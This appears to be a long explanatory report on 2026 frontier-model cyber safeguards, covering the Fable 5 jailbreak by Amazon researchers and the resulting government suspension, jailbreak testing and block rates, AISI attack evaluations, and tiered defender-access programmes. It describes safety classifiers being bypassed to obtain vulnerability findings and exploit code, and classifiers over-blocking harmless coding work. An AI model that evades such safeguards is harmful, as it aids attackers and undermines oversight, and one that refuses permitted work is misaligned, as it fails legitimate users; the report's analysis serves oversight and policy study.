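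The classifiers that provide this protection also block some harmless work. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer unnecessary fallbacks as testing continued.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If that is true and the two versions received similar requests, most of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary.

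### What changed in a week

On 9 June Anthropic said that its safeguards were "robust enough" for a general release. A week earlier, it had said that no developer it knew of, including itself, had built safeguards that robust. Its work on them had started before then, and both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had cyber safeguards before Fable 5 was released. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

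The more important change was probably in what Anthropic required of the safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic said the challenge was to make them both strong and precise enough, since cybersecurity has helpful and destructive uses. With Fable 5, it gave up much of the precision. The public got a model that was excellent at writing software and analysing company accounts, but the classifiers blocked access to most of its security skills.

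On this reading, the two statements are consistent, because Anthropic still could not safely give everyone Mythos-level cyber abilities and released the rest of the model without them. But Anthropic's condition had no threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had met it or relaxed it. The company also had commercial reasons to hurry. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that Anthropic had recently filed papers for a stock market listing and was in a tight race with OpenAI to sell shares.

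The tests Anthropic reported at launch support its claim that the safeguards were strong. The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on tests of offensive cyber skills when nobody tried to evade the safeguards. One outside partner sent harmful requests plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, these were single requests, and a real attacker can continue the conversation and adapt to each refusal.

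Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing. This is probably the most informative result, because a capable attacker would have much more time.

A thousand hours of paid testing is also very little compared with public use. Anthropic later said that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of 200 million users spent an hour trying to break the safeguards, they would spend 2,000 hours in total, though most would be less skilled than the paid testers. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them so slow and costly to develop that it would notice before anyone used them widely.

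### Sixty-three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Glasswing on 7 April. Under the 90-day rule for disclosing vulnerabilities, a maintainer who received a report on 7 April had until 6 July to fix the flaw, 27 days after the release. Every flaw reported after 11 March was still within its 90 days when Fable 5 came out. As of 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

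The newest Glasswing members were announced on 2 June, so any that met the security requirements immediately had the model for only a week before the public release.

Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep attackers from gaining the abilities of Mythos Preview, which would have ended the head start. If attackers had gained those abilities, these dates would be a strong argument that Anthropic released Fable 5 too early. Before 9 June, an attacker who wanted to use Anthropic's best model against an unpatched flaw had to get into a restricted programme; afterwards, the attacker could open an ordinary account and look for a jailbreak. The remaining head start therefore depended on how hard a jailbreak was to find.

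### The suspension

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing launch partner, bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. According to Politico, which Bove cites, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

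The export-control directive against foreign users reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could do this within hours because it hosted the models itself, whereas OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after publishing the model's weights.

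The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. It advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check their AI users' nationality.

Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for findings like this, no developer could release a new one. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

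The government said much less in public. It justified the order on national security grounds and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. When the restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Neither statement explains why officials considered this bypass dangerous enough to justify the order.

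The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted that model's cyber safeguards for its users, so those users did not need a jailbreak. Officials may have been more concerned about which foreigners could use a model this capable than about how well Fable 5 refused requests.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that what the Amazon researchers obtained gave attackers nothing new.

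This is weaker evidence that the method was harmless, because someone else might have used the method to obtain more. Anthropic says the method reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company does not say how much help it gave the weaker models. In Fort's experiments with small models, pointing them to the right code made the task much easier.

US institutions on the government's approved list regained access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, from 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, the day after the export controls ended. Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing members, including those abroad. For a time, a foreign power company in the programme could use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, the model meant for defenders. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, following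 an executive order of 2 June.

### What a 99% block rate means

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time and that, in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

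The figure covers one known technique, not techniques that nobody has reported. Repeated attempts also matter. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks a prompt once will probably block a similar one. A hundred blocked requests would also give Anthropic's monitoring a good chance of noticing the account, so a high block rate is most useful when combined with monitoring for repeated failures.

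The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which presumably affected many ordinary programmers.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed over how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to judge such cases. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its first proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

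| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of attack tasks | It works for many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

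On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain and breadth. Its scores on the other two criteria are less clear, because a simple prompt can be easy to use and, once someone shares it, easy to find. The proposal did not say how to combine the four scores. A jailbreak that lets a few experts build devastating attacks could get the same total as one that lets a million people do something slightly harmful, though the two call for different responses.

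The scale would have helped in June only if the government had accepted both the criteria and the scores. Anthropic would be scoring failures of its own product, and it had already concluded that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor. An independent body could score the same findings with less of a conflict of interest.

Anthropic said it would begin deploying countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. If the scale's top level were reserved for such cases, it would apply only after an attack had begun, so the scores for capability and breadth would have to trigger a strong response earlier. Anthropic also opened a channel for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor such channels around the clock.

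### Mythos inside other products

At the June launch, Anthropic had no clear timeline for letting more defenders use Mythos 5. As a first step, on 21 August it began offering the model's results to people who could not use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model. A product that returns only a security alert or a suggested patch is far less useful to an attacker.

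Anthropic planned to build Mythos 5 into its partners' security products. A hospital's staff might click a button in software they already use, and Mythos 5 would run in the background and return a list of patches. The staff would not be able to ask it to write an exploit. This approach could also speed up AI adoption in critical sectors, which has been slow, because the hospital would not need to learn or approve an entirely new tool.

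Customers on Claude's Enterprise plan could use the model immediately through Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner. The scanner reports each flaw's type and severity and suggests a fix, which a person must approve.

Restricting the output reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a suggested patch can reveal where the flaw is, as Silvanovich warned about patches in general. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository. A dishonest customer could perhaps find flaws in other people's software this way and use a different model to write the exploits. They would still need an Enterprise account, which makes this method less attractive than an anonymous one.

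Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects with patching. This was nearly nine times its earlier cash donations, but the credits could be spent only on Claude. Volunteers who lack time to review patches may need a paid colleague more than they need access to Claude.

### The Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program. The two had run alongside each other for about six months, and under the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models refused fewer requests from vetted security teams. By the time of the merger, Glasswing's members had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. All members of the merged programme have access to Mythos, but what the safeguards allow depends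 on which of three tiers a member is in. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
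| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Defense Access is open to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and independent researchers. An individual needs a paid plan, a government identity document and possibly a live selfie. An organisation has to prove its legal identity and use multi-factor authentication. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires this authentication to be phishing-resistant and bans long-lived access keys, which a thief could reuse.

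Red Team Access is for people whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission. A company's own red team must name its leader, show that the company has a serious security programme, and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It also needs professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Applicants must use company-controlled devices and run background checks on staff.

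An established testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Firms without one need at least two certified testers, recent evidence of client work and a business registration at least a year old. A public credit proves skill, but an attacker may be skilled too, so Anthropic has to rely more on the background checks and the record of permission to establish honesty. Anthropic says that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval.

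Specialized Access is meant for a few organisations that test systems such as flight software, power grids and transfers between banks. Applicants must show they have authority to test these systems and explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic says Defense Access suits most such operators.

Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without new approval for the models they already used. This is a little odd, because Anthropic had chosen many of them for the importance of their code rather than for work that involves attacking power grids. Some would probably have qualified only for a lower tier if they had applied in October. The transition kept their access uninterrupted, but it also gave them the fewest restrictions without the test that newcomers face.

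Some rules apply to every tier. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also requires data retention, except for organisations that already have an exemption. Members may use the programme only on their own code and systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. In an approved managed service, the member's staff run the model, and the customer sees only finished work that those staff have reviewed.

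### How much the tiers restrict

Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The model attempted each challenge five times under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards for users outside the programme blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34.

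The four successes matter because Defense Access is the easiest tier to join. Every attempt that got past the blocks succeeded, so limits on the model's skill provided no further protection. The sample is small, and all four successes may have come from one challenge, but Defense Access might still support an attack.

The model's success rate in the test was also almost the same under the upper two tiers. It succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, which represents Specialized Access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Under Red Team Access, it succeeded 68% of the time, so that tier removed practically all the protection that the classifiers provided for the tested operations. The tiers may differ more on other tasks, because Anthropic still blocks Red Team members from actions such as deploying ransomware or testing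 high-risk safety systems.

### Who decides

The published rules partly address the earlier complaint that Glasswing had no general application route. A small security firm can now see what evidence it needs and apply. But Anthropic still decides who gets access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes give AI companies a new kind of power over the security industry. A security firm's success now depends on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure.

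An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains why the company might refuse an organisation that does honest work. Anthropic considers whether the local government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, since a capable state could use a local security firm to get around the vetting. But a hospital's security contractor could be refused access because of its country's laws or its other clients. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

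## Governments as early testers

Defenders use early access to find and repair flaws in their own software. A government tester runs the model against practice targets, tries to get past its safeguards, and advises the developer and other officials on how dangerous the model is. The tester doesn't repair software, so its work protects people only if someone acts on the advice, for example by delaying a release or strengthening a classifier.

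In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. By the time it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

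Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Testers can then measure what a model is able to do, whereas a public model's refusal to write an exploit doesn't show whether it could have written one. Testers can also leave the safeguards on to measure how hard they are to evade, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did when it made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

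### The executive order of 2 June 2026

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

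The order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. Instead, it gives several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects secret government networks, decides whether a model is above the threshold.

California and New York, by contrast, define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure a developer can work out for itself. Under the federal order, a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) warns that the federal threshold may never become public. If the concern is cyberattacks, measuring skill makes more sense than measuring computing, since a small model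 trained to write exploits could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained for other tasks. But outsiders cannot check a secret threshold, and this one covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

A developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Latham & Watkins point out that the 30 days are counted back from the partners' access, although news reports often counted them from public release, which comes later.

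The difference affects the defenders' head start. Many Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview before the launch. If they started three weeks before it, on 17 March, a full 30-day government window would have had to begin on 15 February, nine days before Anthropic's own staff had the model. Anthropic would have had to shorten the window or make the partners wait. If the public release date is fixed, each day the partners wait for the government leaves them one less day to find and fix flaws.

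The order gives the leading role to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence. It does not mention CAISI, though the agencies must consult the Commerce Department through the standards institute that houses CAISI. CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing with experts from across government, so the same people may do much of the work under both arrangements.

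The order also required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" by 2 July, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. It would coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the findings, and decide which patches are most urgent. This could reduce duplicate reports, which were common in Anthropic's own disclosures. But Latham & Watkins note that the order does not define the clearinghouse's governance or the legal protection of its members. A company might hesitate to describe an unpatched flaw if a regulator could later use the description against it. The order also has no rule on how quickly the clearinghouse must tell a maintainer about a flaw, or whether an intelligence agency may use the flaw in the meantime.

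Trump expressly ruled out using the order's provisions on frontier models to impose a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A developer can therefore refuse to take part and release its model anyway. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who refuse may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners themselves.

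### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework under which developers would submit models. A few days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed several open questions, including how the review process would work, what "frontier model" meant and whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

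The White House met the deadline but did not publish the framework. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details of the final version before a White House briefing on 4 August. Officials planned to share the criteria and test methods only with developers and researchers who needed them.

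The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". Other developers may have used the framework without announcing it, so the number of developers that have used it is unknown.

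The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its test questions, developers could train on them, and details of the hardest tests might help attackers. But it could publish who may apply, how long a review takes, which agency decides and how a developer can contest the decision. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, asked the White House to release the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right made the same request, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer that hasn't seen the rules can't easily judge whether to volunteer.

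### What AISI measured in Mythos Preview

AISI published much more about its tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* begins with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

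These tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. They allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Glasswing's prices, depending on the mix of input and output tokens.

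In the April results, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower, the exercise with industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with such systems.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, the difference on The Last Ones could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least 6 of their 9 combined successes about 18% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

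Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that Glasswing's members received a much stronger version of Mythos than the early one used in some tests. AISI's first published figures therefore probably understated the capabilities of the members' version. This is a general problem with testing before release, because developers keep improving a model while the testers work. A review of an early version can give false reassurance unless the developer must also submit the final one.

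AISI's simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones. They have no staff trying to stop the intruder and lack common defensive tools, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later ones much harder. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

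The tests can also underestimate models. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker using more tokens would probably do better. In AISI's separate set of shorter tasks, the model completed all six of the longest ones every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks therefore cannot measure how much harder a task it could manage. AISI is now building harder exercises with active defences.

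### The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

The US government had a say in who received OpenAI's next major release, as well as a chance to examine it. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, and two cheaper models to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company limited the preview at the government's request, but does not explain why officials asked for this.

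OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for releasing Sol in phases. Sol was much more capable than its predecessor, and tests could not cover every way people might use it or combine it with other tools. Sol had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox, and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but had not produced a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below Critical, the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

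The government's part in choosing the partners is less clear. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here* reports that officials individually approved about 20 companies, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not a strict cap. OpenAI's wording is consistent with this report, but also with the company choosing the partners itself and only sending officials the list.

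Officials made the request five weeks before the framework was due, so they had no settled procedure to follow. OpenAI could probably have refused legally, but it had a strong reason to agree because it had just seen the government use an export-control directive to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI said in its announcement that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders, businesses and partners abroad. It accepted a short delay as the best way to reach a broad release.

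OpenAI wanted to use the preview to learn whether the safeguards interrupted legitimate work. For some risky requests, a classifier paused the answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, which could delay honest users.

The public release came on 9 July, so the preview gave defenders a head start of only 13 days. In the earlier formula, if defenders need 60 days and attackers need 5, that would reduce exposure from 55 days to 42, assuming attackers could use the public version's full abilities. The preview was more useful for adjusting safeguards and satisfying the government than for repairing software.

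### Evidence, consent and politics

Government testing can provide evidence that a developer has no reason to collect or publish. AISI ran The Last Ones on models from competing companies and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it 3 times in 10, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview AISI tested. Such comparisons help outsiders judge how unusual a restricted model is. An intelligence agency can also use what it knows about foreign attackers' existing abilities to judge whether a model would help them. But if its conclusions are classified, the public and other researchers cannot check them.

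Time seriously limits what government testers can do. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models. To match that in 30 days, a government tester would need about 970 GPUs running constantly. The tester doesn't have to repeat OpenAI's work, and a skilled person may find something an automated search missed, but finding nothing in 30 days would still prove little.

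Testers also need the developer's consent to access the model, and in practice the developer decides which version they receive and how long they have it. In late June, Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* relayed a New York Times report that Meta was the only major American developer not taking part and that the government was urging it to join. If a developer can decline the next test after a worrying result, testers have a reason to avoid confronting it. A legal duty to submit models would remove this problem, but it would also give officials more power to delay a release for bad reasons.

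Politics has already affected who does the testing. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his post as head of CAISI after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. There is no public evidence that the dispute changed a test result, but such interference is difficult to detect when the standard is secret. The order also lets the same government test a model and help choose who receives it, so a company that officials dislike could lose access for reasons unrelated to safety.

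Foreign users have even less protection. The order directs CISA to help American agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It makes no similar provision for hospitals or banks abroad, even though many run the same software. Britain can test a model through AISI and warn its own companies, but this does not give British hospitals access to it. The United States could reduce this inequality by agreeing with its allies on criteria for admitting foreign defenders and by accepting their existing vetting.

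The administration has since moved towards checking companies' conduct as well as their models' capabilities. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary one-page accord that includes audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A new federal task force is considering how the government could independently verify companies' safety claims, according to its vice chair, Scott Kupor, in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Under its reported charter, the task force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It has 120 days to report, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began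 with Trump's announcement on 4 October.

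## Tiers for verified defenders at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI began verifying security professionals on 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Glasswing. It had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. High is the lower of the two risk levels in its Preparedness Framework that call for added safeguards. Classifiers checked for suspicious activity and sent risky traffic to GPT-5.2, an older, weaker model, much as Fable 5 later redirected such requests to Opus 4.8.

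OpenAI admitted in *Cyber Safety*, its guide for developers, that the classifiers could mistake honest work for an attack. At first they could restrict a whole account rather than a single request, so a programmer whose work looked suspicious could lose all access to the new model. Programmers could regain access by joining the new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI hoped that very few people would need to join.

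Individuals could get access by verifying their identity online, which according to Willison (2026) meant photographing a government-issued document for Persona, an identity-checking company. Biometric Update adds that OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the condition of the user's device. Companies applied through their OpenAI representative and could get access for an entire team by default. OpenAI presumably relied on these companies to know their own staff.

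Researchers who needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI said it was starting early because it expected many developers, including those that publish open weights, to offer strong cyber models soon, and it wanted defenders to have its best models first.

### The April tiers

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI added further tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code, which is how analysts usually have to study malware. Ordinary members of the programme got existing models with fewer refusals. To use GPT-5.4-Cyber, they had to provide more evidence that they worked in cyber defence.

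OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, compared with about 50 organisations in Glasswing.

These numbers overstate the difference between the two programmes. Most of OpenAI's thousands of verified defenders would get a less restricted version of a model that the public already had. GPT-5.4-Cyber went to only a few hundred users at first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*. Glasswing's 50 members included some of the world's largest companies, so several thousand people may have been able to use Mythos Preview. The main difference was how people got access. An independent researcher could apply to OpenAI with a passport, while Glasswing had no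 general application route.

OpenAI still wrote the criteria, chose who received the most permissive model and could reject applicants. The early participants it named included US Bank and the security companies Zscaler and SpecterOps. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and AISI, the American and British government testers, so they could examine the model's abilities and safeguards.

### The same work at three levels

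OpenAI's React demonstration from May used two requests and showed each at two of the three levels of access to GPT-5.5.

| | Write an exploit for the flaw | Run the exploit against a live website |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.5 | Refused, or offered a harmless substitute | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Wrote it | Declined, and offered to help check the user's own systems |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not shown | Wrote the attack and tried it on a local test machine |

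The two gaps are easy to guess, since ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write the exploit and so would be unlikely to attack a website. In the middle row, trusted access let users check a repair but still limited attacks on systems in use. OpenAI said that its safeguards at this level also continued to block password theft, malware deployment and methods of hiding from a system's owner.

The request to attack a live website did not specify who owned it. OpenAI's rules require permission for such an attack, but checking a user's identity does not establish whether they have it. At the highest tier, OpenAI mostly has to trust that users have permission to attack their targets.

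### Conditions attached to the higher tiers

An account that can get exploits from a model is a target for theft, so OpenAI required stronger logins as it relaxed refusals. The 1 June rule applied to individuals using the most permissive models, while organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resisted phishing. In August, OpenAI extended the requirement to every individual in the programme and began requiring a physical security key. The deadline was initially 1 September, but OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October.

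A physical key is a small device holding a secret that cannot be copied off it. It responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing that a thief can reuse. OpenAI requires a physical key and does not accept a passkey (a login credential that replaces a password) stored on a phone or in a password manager instead. A user who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because support staff cannot restore it.

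OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention. It then kept approval for the programme separate from approval for zero retention, so customers who join and want zero retention must arrange it themselves.

OpenAI was also wary of customers who reached its models through another company's platform, saying in April that it might know less about the user, the purpose of a request and the system the model was working on. Four months later, it offered its permissive models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), customers still need OpenAI's approval first, so it knows which organisations it has admitted. Approval alone does not solve the problem OpenAI described in April, and the announcement does not explain how much of an approved organisation's use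 OpenAI can monitor.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Trusted Access for Cyber is now the access scheme for Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity programme, which began in May. On 10 August, OpenAI divided the scheme into two tiers, Blue and Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. Many defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

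OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier removed the classifier blocks on GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the model's trained refusals. For the Daybreak Red tier, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less.

The company measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login. The table shows its August results alongside the admission rules as of November.

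| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Advanced requests answered | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| Main purpose | General work | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Penetration testing, developing exploits |
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |

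Out of 1,000 such requests, Blue would answer five more than the public version, and Red would answer 935 more. The classifiers made almost no difference on this test because the model refused nearly everything they would have blocked. The test is unfair to Blue in one respect, since Blue is meant for routine defence and the requests were not routine. Similar figures for code review or malware analysis would show whether Blue helps its users, but OpenAI gave none. The test also counted responses without checking whether they worked.

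GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3% of the same requests, so it was still refusing the most trusted customers on more than two in five of them, which fits the complaints. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes one request that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, for a program that would get round a Mac's password prompts and read the cookies saved by a web browser. GPT-5.6 Sol also refused, with and without the classifiers, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. A thief could use such a program to steal data from a laptop, and a penetration tester might use it to show a client what could be stolen.

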